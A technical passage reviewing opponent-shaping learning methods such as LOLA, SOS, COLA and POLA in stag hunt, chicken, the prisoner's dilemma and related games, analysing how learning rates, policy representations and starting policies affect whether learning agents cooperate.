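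They then removed parts of the update, using 100 paired random seeds. Success stayed at 27% with only the correction for the agent's own future learning, but was 42%, the same as for the complete method, with only the correction for the partner's learning, which corresponds to the shaping term. Strengthening the correction steadily raised coverage of the grid, from 29.8% with no correction to 62.8% at the largest strength they tried. Faster learning doesn't explain the difference, because ordinary policy gradients with updates scaled up to Meta-MAPG's size reached only 27.2%. This is good evidence for the mechanism in the algebra above, though well over half the grid still led to hare in the main comparison.

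Lee and colleagues tested LOLA itself in repeated stag hunt. Their LOLA and POLA agents had access to both players' payoffs but not to the opponent's policy, so they fitted a model of that policy to observed actions. They also treated the opponent as a naive learner. On a scale where the worst method in self-play scores 0 and the best scores 1, naive learners scored 0.10, LOLA 0.55 and POLA 0.78. Each score is an average over a run of 50 matches, so it reflects the speed of learning as well as the quality of the final policy.

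*Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* reports the opposite result. In 100 runs each, LOLA, SOS and competitive gradient descent (CGD), which has no shaping term, all ended with an average payoff of about 0.90 per player. In this version of the stag hunt, players get 1 each if both hunt hare and 4 each if both hunt stag, so hardly any runs can have ended with both players hunting stag.

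The payoffs explain part of the disagreement. A lone stag hunter loses 10 here, while a lone hare hunter gets 3, so a naive learner moves towards stag only if its partner hunts stag with probability above 11/12. The rest may come from how the policy is parameterised. To move a pair at 50/50 towards stag, the original LOLA rule needs a look-ahead rate of about 0.05 if the parameters are probabilities, but about 0.83 if they are log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). The paper gives 0.1 as an example of its learning rate. It uses log-odds for at least one of its other games, and its stag hunt result fits log-odds better. If it used log-odds here too, LOLA failed because its shaping term was too small, and the result doesn't show that shaping pushes learners away from stag.

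### Preference-based opponent shaping

*Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* proposes a remedy called PBOS, in which each agent maximises its own payoff plus c times the other's. Here c is a preference parameter, positive for goodwill and negative for hostility. The agents update their policies by applying SOS to these mixed payoffs, and each learns its own c at the same time but more slowly. To decide whether more goodwill is worthwhile, an agent assumes that the other's c will change in proportion to its own, and estimates the proportion from recent changes in both.

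In stag hunt, PBOS reached an average payoff of 3.99, almost the maximum, and the two agents learned c values of 9.26 and 9.24. Those values are large enough to remove the dilemma. When the partner hunts hare, hunting stag instead of hare lowers a player's own payoff by 11 (from 1 to −10) and raises the partner's by 2 (from 1 to 3). An agent with c above 5.5 therefore prefers to hunt stag even if it is certain to hunt alone.

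Much the same happens in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the learned values of c were 0.61 and 0.65. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2, so any c above 0.5 makes cooperation the better choice in every round, whatever the other player does. PBOS matched the payoff of mutual tit-for-tat, but its agents no longer needed to reciprocate. LOLA is known for cooperation between agents that maximize only their own return, and PBOS's high scores are not evidence about such agents.

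PBOS also depends on a partner that returns its goodwill. When a PBOS agent played stag hunt against LOLA, SOS or CGD, its c turned negative and both players ended up hunting hares. The paper attributes such failures to the partner's c staying at zero, which gives the PBOS agent no response to learn from. In the tandem game, the PBOS agent kept a positive c, and a LOLA agent exploited it.

The same paper also tested the methods on randomly generated games with whole-number payoffs between −7 and 7. Across 5,000 games, the two players' combined payoff averaged 2.84 for PBOS, 2.59 for LOLA, 2.58 for SOS and 2.57 for CGD. Always reaching the best equilibrium would have given 3.50. LOLA's lead over CGD is negligible, which suggests that shaping neither helps nor harms the pair much in an arbitrary game, and that its effects show up in games chosen for a particular conflict of interest.

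### Chicken: when shaping leads to a crash

In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Willi and colleagues used these payoffs:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| Player 1 goes straight | +1, −1 | −100, −100 |

A single round of chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one player swerves and the other goes straight, and each player prefers the one in which the other swerves. In the third, both swerve with probability 0.99. Mutual swerving with certainty is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain a point by going straight.

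Player 1's own gradient is 99 − 100q, so a naive learner moves towards swerving unless its opponent swerves more than 99% of the time. At p = q = 0.5, this gradient is 49 and the shaping term is −5,100η, which outweighs it once η exceeds about 0.0096. The shaping term is negative because player 2 has less need to swerve the more often player 1 does. Player 1 therefore gains by going straight, which makes player 2's next update favour swerving.

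Both players reason in the same way, and neither accounts for the other's shaping. If they start with equal probabilities, the total gradient is negative everywhere once η passes about 0.0098, so both learn to go straight and get −100 in every round. Unequal starts can prevent this, because a player that is almost certain to swerve keeps swerving against one that is almost certain to go straight.

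Anticipation makes this worse, because player 1 expects player 2 to swerve more after its next step, and going straight is the best reply. In the full Taylor form, which includes this term, the sign at 50/50 flips at about 0.005. With anticipation but no shaping, it flips at 0.01. This is a problem for SOS, the method of Letcher and colleagues, because it can shrink the shaping term but keeps the anticipation.

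#### What Willi and colleagues found

Willi and colleagues trained pairs of agents to play chicken at look-ahead rates of 0.04 and 0.5. At the higher rate, agents using Taylor LOLA and SOS crashed, while those using exact LOLA, higher-order LOLA, COLA and CGD swerved.

Taylor and exact LOLA are the same rule in the calculation above. They split here because Willi and colleagues wrote each policy as the log-odds of swerving, which changes the calculation in two ways.

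The first is scale. A small change in log-odds changes the probability by p(1 − p) times as much, or a quarter as much at p = 0.5. This factor appears once in the naive gradient but three times in the shaping and anticipation terms. At 50/50 the critical look-ahead rates are therefore 16 times higher, at about 0.15 for the original rule and 0.08 for the full Taylor form. Willi and colleagues used two rates, one below both of these values and one above both.

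The second is curvature. Suppose both players start at 50/50 with a rate of 0.5. Player 1 predicts that player 2's log-odds of swerving will rise by about 6.1, which would take player 2's probability of swerving to 0.998. Exact LOLA uses that probability, but Taylor LOLA extends a straight line from the starting point and gets an impossible probability of about 2.03. Because Taylor LOLA badly overestimates how far player 2 will give way, it lowers player 1's log-odds by about 33 in one step. Player 1 then practically never swerves, and it can't recover because the gradient with respect to log-odds is almost zero there.

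From the same start, exact LOLA also moves towards going straight, but its log-odds of swerving fall by only 0.27, which lowers the probability from 0.50 to about 0.43. Later updates can still correct that. This example shows why the Taylor form fails so abruptly at high rates, but it doesn't prove that exact LOLA will end up swerving. It also covers only one starting point, whereas the experiments used random starts in which the players usually differed.

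With these payoffs, the drivers' combined score is 0 whether both swerve or only one does. A combined score near zero therefore shows that the agents avoided the crash, not that both swerved. Avoiding the crash doesn't require shaping either, since CGD also managed it.

#### Payoffs that reveal who gives way

Hutter's version of chicken does separate these outcomes. Each player gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if they crash. If only one swerves, that player gets 0 and the other gets 40. The average payoff per player is therefore 30 when both swerve, but 20 when one always gives way.

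Hutter's agents play a single round, but each can predict the other's move and make its own swerving depend on that prediction. Each pair took 1,000 learning steps, with a learning rate of 1 and a look-ahead rate between 0.1 and 100. In 100 runs at each setting, naive learners always ended with one player swerving and the other going straight. Exact LOLA made mutual swerving the most likely outcome, but only at intermediate look-ahead rates, and even there the benefit was small. Agents averaged 22.5 when both used a look-ahead rate of 1 and 21.2 when both used a rate of 3, with error margins of nearly 4 points. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same kind of agents, where mutual cooperation also gave 30, the averages were 28.8 and 29.8.

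SOS never did significantly better than naive learning in this game. The first-order versions of both LOLA and SOS did even worse at large look-ahead rates, with each agent going straight because it expected the other to swerve. Hutter traces the failure of SOS to its safeguard, which keeps the update aligned with LookAhead's direction rather than the naive learner's. When both agents are going straight, the naive gradient points towards swerving, but LookAhead's may not, because LookAhead assumes that the other agent is about to swerve.

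Unequal look-ahead rates led to exploitation. An exact LOLA agent with a rate of 3 averaged 33.0 against one with a rate of 1, which averaged 9.8. But a higher rate was not always better. An agent with a rate of 10 averaged 0 against one with a rate of 1, which scored almost the full 40. Someone choosing an agent to play on their behalf would want the rate that forces the other side to yield, so the choice of rate creates the same conflict of interest that the drivers face in chicken.

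Lee and colleagues' results on repeated chicken are also unfavourable to shaping. Their payoffs are milder: 3 each for mutual swerving, 1 and 4 when only one player swerves, and 0 each for a crash. On their self-play scale from 0 to 1, naive learners scored 0.85, LOLA 0.52 and POLA 0.08, with the model-free shapers about as low as POLA. Under the same rules, LOLA had scored well above naive learners in stag hunt. In chicken, two shapers each tried to make the other give way, and they did worse than two naive learners.

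## Does cooperation survive a different starting policy or policy representation?

LOLA does better in the iterated prisoner's dilemma than in chicken, but even there its success depends on two choices that don't change the payoffs: the policy that learning starts from, and how the experimenter represents policies as numbers.

### Where the learners start

Naive learning can reach tit-for-tat if it starts close enough to it, but Zhao and colleagues report that it never does from near-random policies. So the familiar claim that LOLA cooperates but naive learning does not holds only for one region of starting policies.

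Most starting policies came from a fairly small region of the policy space. Letcher and colleagues drew their starting parameters from a normal distribution centred on a 50% chance of cooperation, with a variance of 1. A probability can't vary that widely, so the parameters must be log-odds. Willi and colleagues state that theirs are log-odds, and they used the same variance. About 95% of such draws give a probability between 0.12 and 0.88. A pair of players has ten probabilities, and in about 63% of starts all ten lie in that range. Such pairs fill less than 7% of the space of possible pairs. Tit-for-tat and constant defection lie at the corners of that space.

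Starts that favour naive learners are rare under this distribution. When both players react only to each other's last move, cooperating raises a player's return only if the opponent's reciprocity gap is above 0.52. About 4% of randomly drawn players have a gap that large, and both players have one in about one pair in 700. Letcher and colleagues ran 300 pairs for each method, so they probably never drew such a pair.

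Within this region, LOLA's advantage is repeatable. In Letcher and colleagues' runs, LOLA and SOS mostly learned tit-for-tat, while naive learning and three other methods without a shaping term mostly defected. Willi and colleagues found that, at a look-ahead rate of 1, exact LOLA, the full Taylor form and SOS learned tit-for-tat, but competitive gradient descent did not.

LOLA should have its own unfavourable starting policies. Suppose both players start by cooperating with the same probability q in every state, and their parameters are log-odds. If player 2 stays unconditional, the original LOLA rule makes player 1 return cooperation more often only when the look-ahead rate exceeds a level proportional to 1/(q(1 − q)²). Compared with random play (q = 0.5), the required rate is about 1.5 times as high at q = 0.1, 13 times as high at q = 0.01 (near-constant defection) and 14 times as high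 at q = 0.9 (near-constant cooperation). These figures are a rough guide, because a real player 2 would soon become conditional too.

A favourable start may also not be enough to sustain cooperation. Hutter tested this in a one-round prisoner's dilemma where each agent can simulate the other before choosing. The agents began close to conditional cooperators. They simulated the other 95% of the time, and cooperated with probability 0.95 if the simulated opponent cooperated and 0.05 if it defected. Naive pairs and LOLA pairs both cooperated at first, and both became more forgiving. With the shaping term, LOLA agents also kept simulating almost every time, which preserved their opponents' incentive to cooperate.

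None of the SOS, COLA and POLA papers maps the outcome of the repeated prisoner's dilemma over the whole space of starting policies. One obstacle is the size of the space, since trying only five values for each of a pair's ten probabilities would take almost ten million runs. Willi and colleagues sampled log-odds from −7 to 7 (probabilities from about 0.001 to 0.999), but they used those samples to train COLA's update networks and to compare its updates with LOLA's. The agents still started near random play.

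*Meta-Value Learning* (Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville, 2023) studies a much smaller problem, the Logistic Game, which has only two parameters. It maps each outcome's full basin of attraction, meaning the set of starting points from which learning reaches that outcome. LOLA enlarged the basin of the better outcome only slightly. The paper's own method, which follows the gradient of a discounted sum of returns over many future learning steps, reached the better outcome from every start. A similar map for the prisoner's dilemma might show a larger gain for LOLA, but runs that all begin near the middle can't establish that.

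### Why identical policies get different updates

The effect of a gradient step depends on a policy's parameters as well as its behaviour. In a tiny network whose log-odds of cooperating are the product of two weights, w and v, the weights (1, 1) and (4, ¼) both give log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance of cooperation. A small gradient step changes the log-odds in proportion to w² + v², which is 2 for the first pair and about 16 for the second. The second agent therefore changes about eight times as much, although both behaved identically before the step.

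In a larger network, each weight affects several states at once, so the weights influence the direction of the policy change as well as its size. LOLA is especially sensitive to this because it also differentiates through a predicted step that depends on the opponent's weights. Zhao and colleagues applied a single LOLA update to two networks with the same architecture and policy but different weights, and the resulting policies were very different.

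The problem can also occur without a network. Zhao and colleagues applied an invertible change of basis to a five-entry table, so the new parameters could still express every policy. In an ordinary table, each state's log-odds of cooperating are a separate parameter. In the transformed table, one parameter sets the log-odds for the state in which the agent has just cooperated and its opponent has defected. The log-odds in each of the other four states equal that state's own parameter minus twice this shared parameter.

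The effect on learning is large. Suppose a gradient would lower all five log-odds by 1 in the ordinary table, a uniform move towards defection. In the transformed table, the same gradient lowers four of them by 15 and raises the fifth by 7. A gradient towards tit-for-tat would change the ordinary table by +1 after the other player cooperates, −1 after the other defects and 0 on the opening move. In the transformed table, the changes become +7 after cooperation, +6 on the opening move, +5 after mutual defection and −3 after the agent was exploited. Most of the reciprocity is lost, since only the last of these changes is towards defection.

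### The one-step-memory experiments

POLA avoids this by limiting changes in behaviour. Zhao and colleagues tested a version called outer POLA on agents that remember one round. It chooses new parameters θ̃ to maximise

V¹(θ̃, θ² + Δθ²(θ̃)) − β D(π, π̃)

where Δθ² is the opponent's predicted naive step, π and π̃ are player 1's old and new policies, and β sets the strength of the penalty. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged equally over the five states. A LOLA step solves a similar problem, but with a straight-line approximation to the return and a penalty on the squared distance between old and new parameters.

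Zhao and colleagues ran each combination of method and representation 20 times. Their cooperation factor f sets the payoffs, and f = 1.33 is equivalent to LOLA's usual prisoner's dilemma. These are the average probabilities of cooperating at that value:

| Method and representation | Opening move | Both cooperated | Only the other cooperated | Only the agent cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
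| Naive, table | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| LOLA, transformed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Outer POLA, table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Outer POLA, network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Outer POLA, transformed table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 |

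After mutual cooperation, LOLA's probability of cooperating again is 1.00 with a table, 0.41 with a network and 0.00 with the transformed table. Outer POLA's stays at 0.99 or above. With the transformed table, LOLA's policy cooperates only after being exploited, the same pattern as in the first calculation above. Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because Zhao and colleagues adjusted LOLA's learning rate and look-ahead rate until results stopped improving.

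The figures for play after mutual cooperation can be misleading on their own. Naive learners score 0.19 there even though they defect, presumably because they almost never reach that state and so learn little about it. LOLA's network agents usually open with defection and then stay there, which makes 0.41 look better than their actual play. If two agents both used the average probabilities for LOLA's network, they would earn about −1.95 per round on LOLA's payoff scale, close to mutual defection. Two agents using outer POLA's network averages would earn about −1.17. (The real average rewards may differ, since individual runs varied.)

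Outer POLA is also only approximately independent of representation. Its network agents cooperated 45% of the time after being exploited, compared with 8% for its tabular agents. Zhao and colleagues prove exact invariance for an ideal version of POLA if each update has a unique best solution. Networks don't meet that condition, because different weights can produce the same policy. Outer POLA also models the opponent's step as an ordinary gradient step, which depends on the opponent's parameters.

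### How much do the payoffs matter?

LOLA has less difficulty with networks as cooperation becomes more rewarding. The table compares the network results with the least that responses to cooperation and to defection must differ for cooperating to be worthwhile.

| f | Gap needed | LOLA: opening move | LOLA: after mutual cooperation | Outer POLA: opening move | Outer POLA: after mutual cooperation |
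|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 1.25 | 0.63 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| 1.33 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 1.4 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| 1.6 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

LOLA can produce cooperation with networks: at f = 1.6, a network trained with LOLA cooperates after mutual cooperation with probability 0.97. But LOLA's success with a network changes fastest around the usual payoffs. A researcher would conclude that LOLA fails with networks after testing only f = 1.25, or that it mostly works after testing only f = 1.6.

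Better payoffs helped LOLA much less with the transformed table. At f = 1.6, it cooperated with probability 0.87 after being exploited and 0.10 in every other state. These averages are almost exactly what we would see if 2 of the 20 runs learned the distorted form of tit-for-tat described above and the other 18 learned the usual defecting pattern. Outer POLA did poorly with the transformed table only at the harshest payoffs (f = 1.1), where it cooperated 60% of the time on the first move and 87% of the time after mutual cooperation.

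### Guessing the opponent's representation

An agent that sees only its opponent's moves has to choose how to represent the opponent's policy and then fit a model of it. Zhao and colleagues isolated the effect of this choice by giving every agent a tabular policy and varying only its model of the opponent. They assumed unlimited data for fitting the model, so estimation noise did not affect the results.

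LOLA still learned reciprocity when its model of the opponent was a table or a network. With a table transformed differently from the one above, its probability of cooperating after mutual cooperation fell to 0.23. POLA's was 1.00 with all three models. Zhao and colleagues suggest that LOLA still works with a network model because the opponent's predicted step usually points towards defection in every state, whatever the representation. The agent learns when to reciprocate through its own update, which relies on second derivatives and is more fragile. This would explain why LOLA did well with a network as its model of the opponent but badly with a network as its own policy.

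### Policies that remember the whole game

Zhao and colleagues then removed the one-round memory limit by giving each agent a recurrent network with 64 hidden units, which reads the moves in order and carries information forward. The agents played 50-round games at f = 1.33, in batches of 2,000, and learned from sampled games instead of exact returns. They ran each method with 10 random seeds.

LOLA-DiCE pairs sometimes learned reciprocity but often ended up always defecting, so their average score was low. Zhao and colleagues tried eight look-ahead rates between 0.005 and 0.2, along with a few other settings, and none made reciprocity more consistent. POLA-DiCE, the version of POLA for sampled games, almost always produced mutual cooperation. A variant that fitted a model of its opponent behaved similarly.

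The trained policies also played against a fixed opponent that always defects. Mutual defection is worth 0 on this payoff scale, so 0 is the best score available against that opponent. POLA-DiCE agents scored close to 0 by defecting with high probability. This result and their high scores against each other rule out both unconditional cooperation and constant defection. They don't show how the agents respond to a single accidental defection, or whether they exploit an opponent that always cooperates.

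### What POLA costs

POLA addresses the representation problem but requires much more computation. In the full-history game, each update takes 200 outer steps, and each step requires three batches of simulated games. The total is 600 batches, or 1.2 million games, compared with two batches for a LOLA-DiCE update. One seed took 8 to 10 hours on a GPU, whereas most of the one-step-memory experiments took minutes on CPUs.

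The comparison between the methods is fairer than it looks from those numbers. Zhao and colleagues plotted progress against outer steps, and a LOLA-DiCE update counts as one outer step. Counted this way, POLA-DiCE used only 1.5 times as many games as LOLA-DiCE, a difference they say would not change their conclusions. They also tried to simulate fewer games by training repeatedly on the same ones, but doing this for the outer steps made reciprocity much less consistent.

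POLA also adds settings to tune, including two penalty strengths and the number of outer steps. Cutting the outer penalty from 100 to 30 or doubling it to 200 made little difference. Results were more sensitive to the inner penalty and the look-ahead rate. To simulate games, POLA also needs the rules of the environment and either the opponent's policy or a model of it.

The POLA results don't establish whether cooperation depends on the starting policy. Zhao and colleagues started from near-random policies in all the one-step-memory experiments, and standard network initialization also produces near-random play. Their results show that cooperation can survive a change of policy representation when the starting policies are near random.

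### Reproductions since 2025

In 2026, Lee and colleagues checked their implementation of outer POLA against Zhao and colleagues' code before using it in their tournaments. The two agreed to within one part in a billion, and the new implementation reproduced the published figure and table that Lee and colleagues had chosen as targets. A coding error in either implementation is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

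Outer POLA did much worse under the tournament's own conditions. In prisoner's dilemma self-play, on the same 0-to-1 scale as in stag hunt and chicken, POLA scored 0.058, LOLA 0.428 and naive learners 0.031. All three used tabular policies, so a difficult policy representation doesn't explain POLA's low score. The payoffs were the textbook 5, 3, 1 and 0, and POLA and LOLA again had to infer the opponent's policy, from matches of only 20 rounds. As in stag hunt, a low score could reflect slow learning as well as a poor final policy. The result shows that POLA's advantage over LOLA can reverse when several conditions change together, but it doesn't contradict the 2022 experiments.

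Two newer shaping methods failed the same kind of check. LOQA, which shapes through estimates of how much the opponent values each action, reproduced its published prisoner's dilemma policy on one of three seeds with the settings in its paper, and on none of three with those in its released code. The related method Advantage Alignment failed on all six seeds, though Lee and colleagues had to rebuild it because it had no released code for this game. A seed fixes the starting weights and the other random draws, so LOQA's one success in three may mean it is sensitive to its starting weights. Three seeds are too few to tell whether the cause is that sensitivity or a missing implementation detail.

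DUOS, an update rule that Lee and colleagues discovered by machine search, takes an approach similar to POLA's. It first sets a change in log-odds for each state, then adjusts the network's weights to produce that change. Starting from log-odds with a standard deviation of 1, pairs of DUOS agents cooperated in 93.4% of rounds across 50 matches, and in 99.8% by the end. However, whenever the search paired the rule with itself, both copies were credited with their average return. This directly rewarded the rule for helping its partner, so its cooperation is weaker evidence about self-interested learners than LOLA's is.

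## Does cooperation survive different learning rates?

Whether LOLA agents cooperate also depends on three learning rates: the agent's own, the one it assumes its opponent uses, and the one its opponent actually uses. Many papers set all three to the same value, which makes their separate effects hard to see.

### Three rates, often under one symbol

In the original LOLA rule, the agent's own step size, δ, multiplies both the naive gradient and the shaping term, so changing it affects the length of each update but not its direction. The look-ahead rate, η, multiplies only the shaping term, so changing it affects the direction. The rule doesn't use the opponent's actual rate, δ₂, so it can't correct η when η is a poor estimate of δ₂.

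Foerster and colleagues wrote δ and η as separate symbols, and *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* does the same. Letcher and colleagues use one number for both (r below). So do Willi and colleagues, who note that the assumed rate may differ from the actual one but keep the two equal for simplicity. Doubling r doubles the naive part of each step and quadruples the shaping part.

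The effect of a learning rate also depends on the scale of the payoffs. Doubling every payoff has the same effect on LOLA as doubling both δ and η. At γ = 0.96, the discounted sum of rewards is 25 times the average reward, so an agent that maximises the average needs a look-ahead rate 25 times as high to get the same balance between the two terms of the LOLA update. Hutter, whose games last one round, chose large payoffs so that the opponent's next step would noticeably change an agent's gradient.

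### How high the look-ahead rate must be

The iterated prisoner's dilemma has a minimum useful look-ahead rate, which we can calculate for two players who start learning from random play. The parameters are log-odds, and the return is the discounted sum of payoffs. Each of the four states after the opening accounts for 6 discounted rounds. Cooperating lowers a player's payoff by one point per round, and a small change in log-odds changes the probability of cooperating by a quarter as much, so player 1's own gradient is −6/4 = −1.5 in each state.

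In the two states where player 2 has just cooperated, the shaping term is

2 × 0.96 × (1² + 4 × 6²) × η/64 ≈ 4.35η

where the bracket adds up the squared visits to player 2's five states. In the two states where player 2 has just defected, the term has the opposite sign. The anticipation term in the full Taylor form adds a quarter as much again, for a total of about 5.4η. Player 1 therefore becomes more likely to return cooperation only if η is above about 0.28, or 0.34 under the original two-term rule.

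Below that level, cooperation is unlikely, because the probability of returning cooperation must rise from 0.5 for the reciprocity gap to reach the required 0.52. At η = 0.03, LOLA's extra terms cancel only 11% of the pull towards defection, so the agent behaves almost like a naive learner.

High learning rates cause a different problem. Foerster and colleagues derived their rule assuming that the opponent takes a small step. From the same random start, a player with η = 0.03 predicts that its opponent's probability of cooperating will fall from 50% to 49%. At η = 1 the prediction is 18%, and a straight-line approximation gives 12.5%, which is still tolerable. At η = 10 the approximation gives −325%, which is impossible. Exact LOLA still gives a valid probability, but it predicts an opponent so certain to defect that small changes in player 1's policy barely alter the prediction, so player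 1 has almost nothing to shape.

### The prisoner's dilemma at two rates

Willi and colleagues ran the repeated prisoner's dilemma with r at 0.03, well below the threshold just calculated, and at 1.0, well above it.

| Method | r = 0.03 | r = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, SOS | Defection | Tit-for-tat |
| Competitive gradient descent | Defection | Defection |
| Higher-order LOLA | Defection | Diverges, with high losses |
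| COLA | Defection | Near-optimal joint payoff, noisier policy |

LOLA's best-known result thus disappears when the rate is low enough. Slow learning probably isn't the reason, since the agents moved from their random start towards defection. The calculation assumes that the agents maximise the discounted sum of rewards. If they maximised the average reward, the threshold would be about 6.9, and LOLA should have failed at 1.0 too. Two rates are too few to show where the change happens or how sudden it is.

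The paper's introduction states that COLA does not find tit-for-tat at the higher rate, but its results section calls the policy "qualitatively similar to tit-for-tat", though noisier. Both descriptions could fit a policy that usually reciprocates but is rarely certain to. The size of the policy's reciprocity gap would settle this, but the paper shows the first player's policy only as a plot.

COLA's result is also an imperfect test of consistent shaping. A "consistency loss" measures how far COLA's two learned updates are from being correct responses to each other. This loss was 1.06 in the prisoner's dilemma at r = 1.0, compared with 0.002 in matching pennies at r = 10. Willi and colleagues acknowledge that the prisoner's dilemma loss is high, so some of the noise in the policy may come from networks that hadn't learned consistent updates.

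The conflict between low and high rates is clearer in higher-order LOLA. At r = 0.03, each extra order of reasoning made the agents' models of each other more accurate, and the fourth-order version's loss was below 10⁻⁶, but shaping was too weak to prevent defection. At r = 1.0, where LOLA cooperates, the fourth-order version's loss was 381.

### Tuning did not rescue LOLA-DiCE

Zhao and colleagues were able to get cooperation by tuning the learning rate when policies were stored as tables, but not with neural networks at the usual payoffs.

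Zhao and colleagues' most detailed sweep was for LOLA-DiCE on the full-history game. The reported runs used a look-ahead rate of 0.05, and rates of 0.005, 0.015, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07, 0.1 and 0.2 gave similar or worse results. They also tried a few values above and below their step size of 0.003, a few learning rates for the network that estimates returns, and two look-ahead steps instead of one. None of these changes made reciprocity more consistent.

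This is fairly good evidence that the look-ahead rate wasn't the main obstacle. The values span a factor of 40, and neither end of the range did better than the middle. The agents' own updates used Adam, an optimiser that evens out the size of gradients, so raising η changed mainly the direction of each step. POLA-DiCE, which almost always produced cooperation in this game, used an inner learning rate of 0.005, the lowest value in LOLA-DiCE's sweep. So a low look-ahead rate can be enough when the method also limits how far behaviour changes. Combinations, such as a much higher look-ahead rate with a much smaller step in the agents' own updates, remain largely untested.

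### When high rates prevent convergence

In matching pennies, LOLA usually settles at the 50/50 equilibrium. Willi and colleagues tested the single-round game with log-odds as parameters and a high rate (r = 10). LOLA and SOS mostly failed to converge, but COLA converged faster than it did at low rates. They also compared several orders of LOLA with two versions of COLA, trained for 80,000 and 800 steps. The players' losses tended to vary less during learning when the updates were more consistent.

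The Hamiltonian game explains this result with simpler algebra. Player 1 chooses x and has loss xy, and player 2 chooses y and has loss −xy. Both want a low loss, and the only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Player 1 predicts that player 2's next naive step will add rx to y, so it tries to reduce x(y + rx), whose gradient is y + 2rx. By the same reasoning, player 2's gradient is −x + 2ry. One LOLA step gives

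x ← (1 − 2r²)x − ry

y ← (1 − 2r²)y + rx

and multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by

(1 − 2r²)² + r² = 1 − 3r² + 4r⁴

A value below 1 means the players approach the equilibrium. Willi and colleagues also derive the only linear update that is consistent in this game. Its factor simplifies to (1 + r²)/(1 + 2r²)², which is below 1 at every positive rate.

| r | Naive learning | LOLA | Consistent update |
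|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 1.2 | 2.44 | 4.97 | 0.16 |
| 2.5 | 7.25 | 138.5 | 0.04 |

LOLA converges fastest at r = 0.61, where the factor is 0.44, and moves away from the equilibrium once r exceeds about 0.87. Above that value, the pull towards zero is so strong that each player overshoots and lands further out on the other side. Willi and colleagues prove that SOS also diverges when r is above 1, however much it shrinks the shaping term. This is consistent with the convergence proof of Letcher and colleagues, which covers only sufficiently small rates.

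Near its equilibrium, matching pennies behaves like the Hamiltonian game with a quarter of the learning rate. A rate of 10 in matching pennies therefore corresponds to 2.5 in the table, where LOLA multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by more than 100. The critical rate for matching pennies is about 3.5. Farther from equilibrium, the probabilities flatten off near 0 and 1, so this calculation explains why LOLA can't settle at 50/50 but not where it goes instead.

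#### The own step causes this failure

In the Hamiltonian game, the consistent update is LOLA's step divided by 1 + 2r², so it points in the same direction. An ordinary LOLA agent with look-ahead rate r would therefore make identical moves if it reduced its own step size to r/(1 + 2r²), which is about 0.19 at r = 2.5.

With separate rates, two LOLA players converge in this game whenever

δ < 4η/(1 + 4η²)

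For η = 2.5 the limit is about 0.38, so LOLA can look far ahead here without becoming unstable, as long as its own steps are short. The experiments at r = 10 don't test this possibility, because raising the look-ahead rate also raised the step size.

The same coupling affects comparisons of speed. The Hamiltonian plots by Willi and colleagues show COLA at learning rates of 0.1 and 0.9, but the other methods only at 0.1. The consistent update has a factor of 0.26 at a rate of 0.9, while LOLA has a factor of 0.97 at 0.1. LOLA would have a factor of 0.44 at its best rate, so most of the visible difference comes from the choice of rate.

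### When a smaller step doesn't help

The tandem game has a fault that no choice of δ can repair. As before, two riders push with forces x and y, and naive learners settle at x + y = 1. The full Taylor form of LOLA stops moving where

(1 − 4r)(x + y) = 1 − 2r

so x + y = (1 − 2r)/(1 − 4r). At r = 0.1 this is the 4/3 given earlier, with an average loss of 4/9. At r = 0.2, x + y is 3 and the average loss is 6. At r = 0.24 they are 13 and 156, and from r = 0.25 upwards the riders never settle.

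If we separate the rates, the resting point depends on η but not δ, because δ multiplies the whole update and so doesn't change where the update is zero. Lowering δ only makes the riders reach the same bad outcome more slowly. Letcher and colleagues note that the loss becomes negligible as the rate shrinks, but object that learning would then be arbitrarily slow. That objection applies when η and δ are the same rate. An agent could keep δ large and lower only η, though it would then give up shaping.

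Consistency doesn't remove the fault either. In the linear solutions that Willi and colleagues derive, consistent riders at r = 0.1 settle at x + y = 1.17, with an average loss of 0.2, which is lower than LOLA's but higher than naive learning's. At r = 1, consistent riders settle at x + y = 2, while LOLA, SOS and eighth-order LOLA all diverged in the paper's experiments.

SOS was meant to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma and avoid this failure in the tandem game. Letcher and colleagues showed that it cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma at r = 1 and avoided the failure in the tandem game at r = 0.1. Using different rates isn't an error, since rates have different effects in different games, but the choice of rate for each game is part of the result.

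### A game where low rates give an unfair result

The ultimatum game gives another reason to want a high look-ahead rate. A proposer splits $10 either fairly ($5 each) or unfairly ($8 for the proposer and $2 for the responder). The responder always accepts a fair split but can reject an unfair one, which leaves both with nothing. In a single round, the responder earns more by accepting $2 than by rejecting it, so a naive responder learns to accept. A shaping responder may reject unfair splits to make fair offers more attractive to the proposer.

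Willi and colleagues found that every method reached the unfair split at r = 0.2. At r = 5, COLA consistently reached the fair split, while LOLA, SOS and competitive gradient descent didn't. With log-odds as parameters and both players at 50%, the full Taylor form makes the responder reject more often once η exceeds 0.47, which fits the result at 0.2. But the proposer also shapes the responder, so each player tries to make the other give in, as in chicken. Above η = 1, the proposer moves towards unfair offers, because a responder who expects few fair offers gains more by accepting unfair ones.

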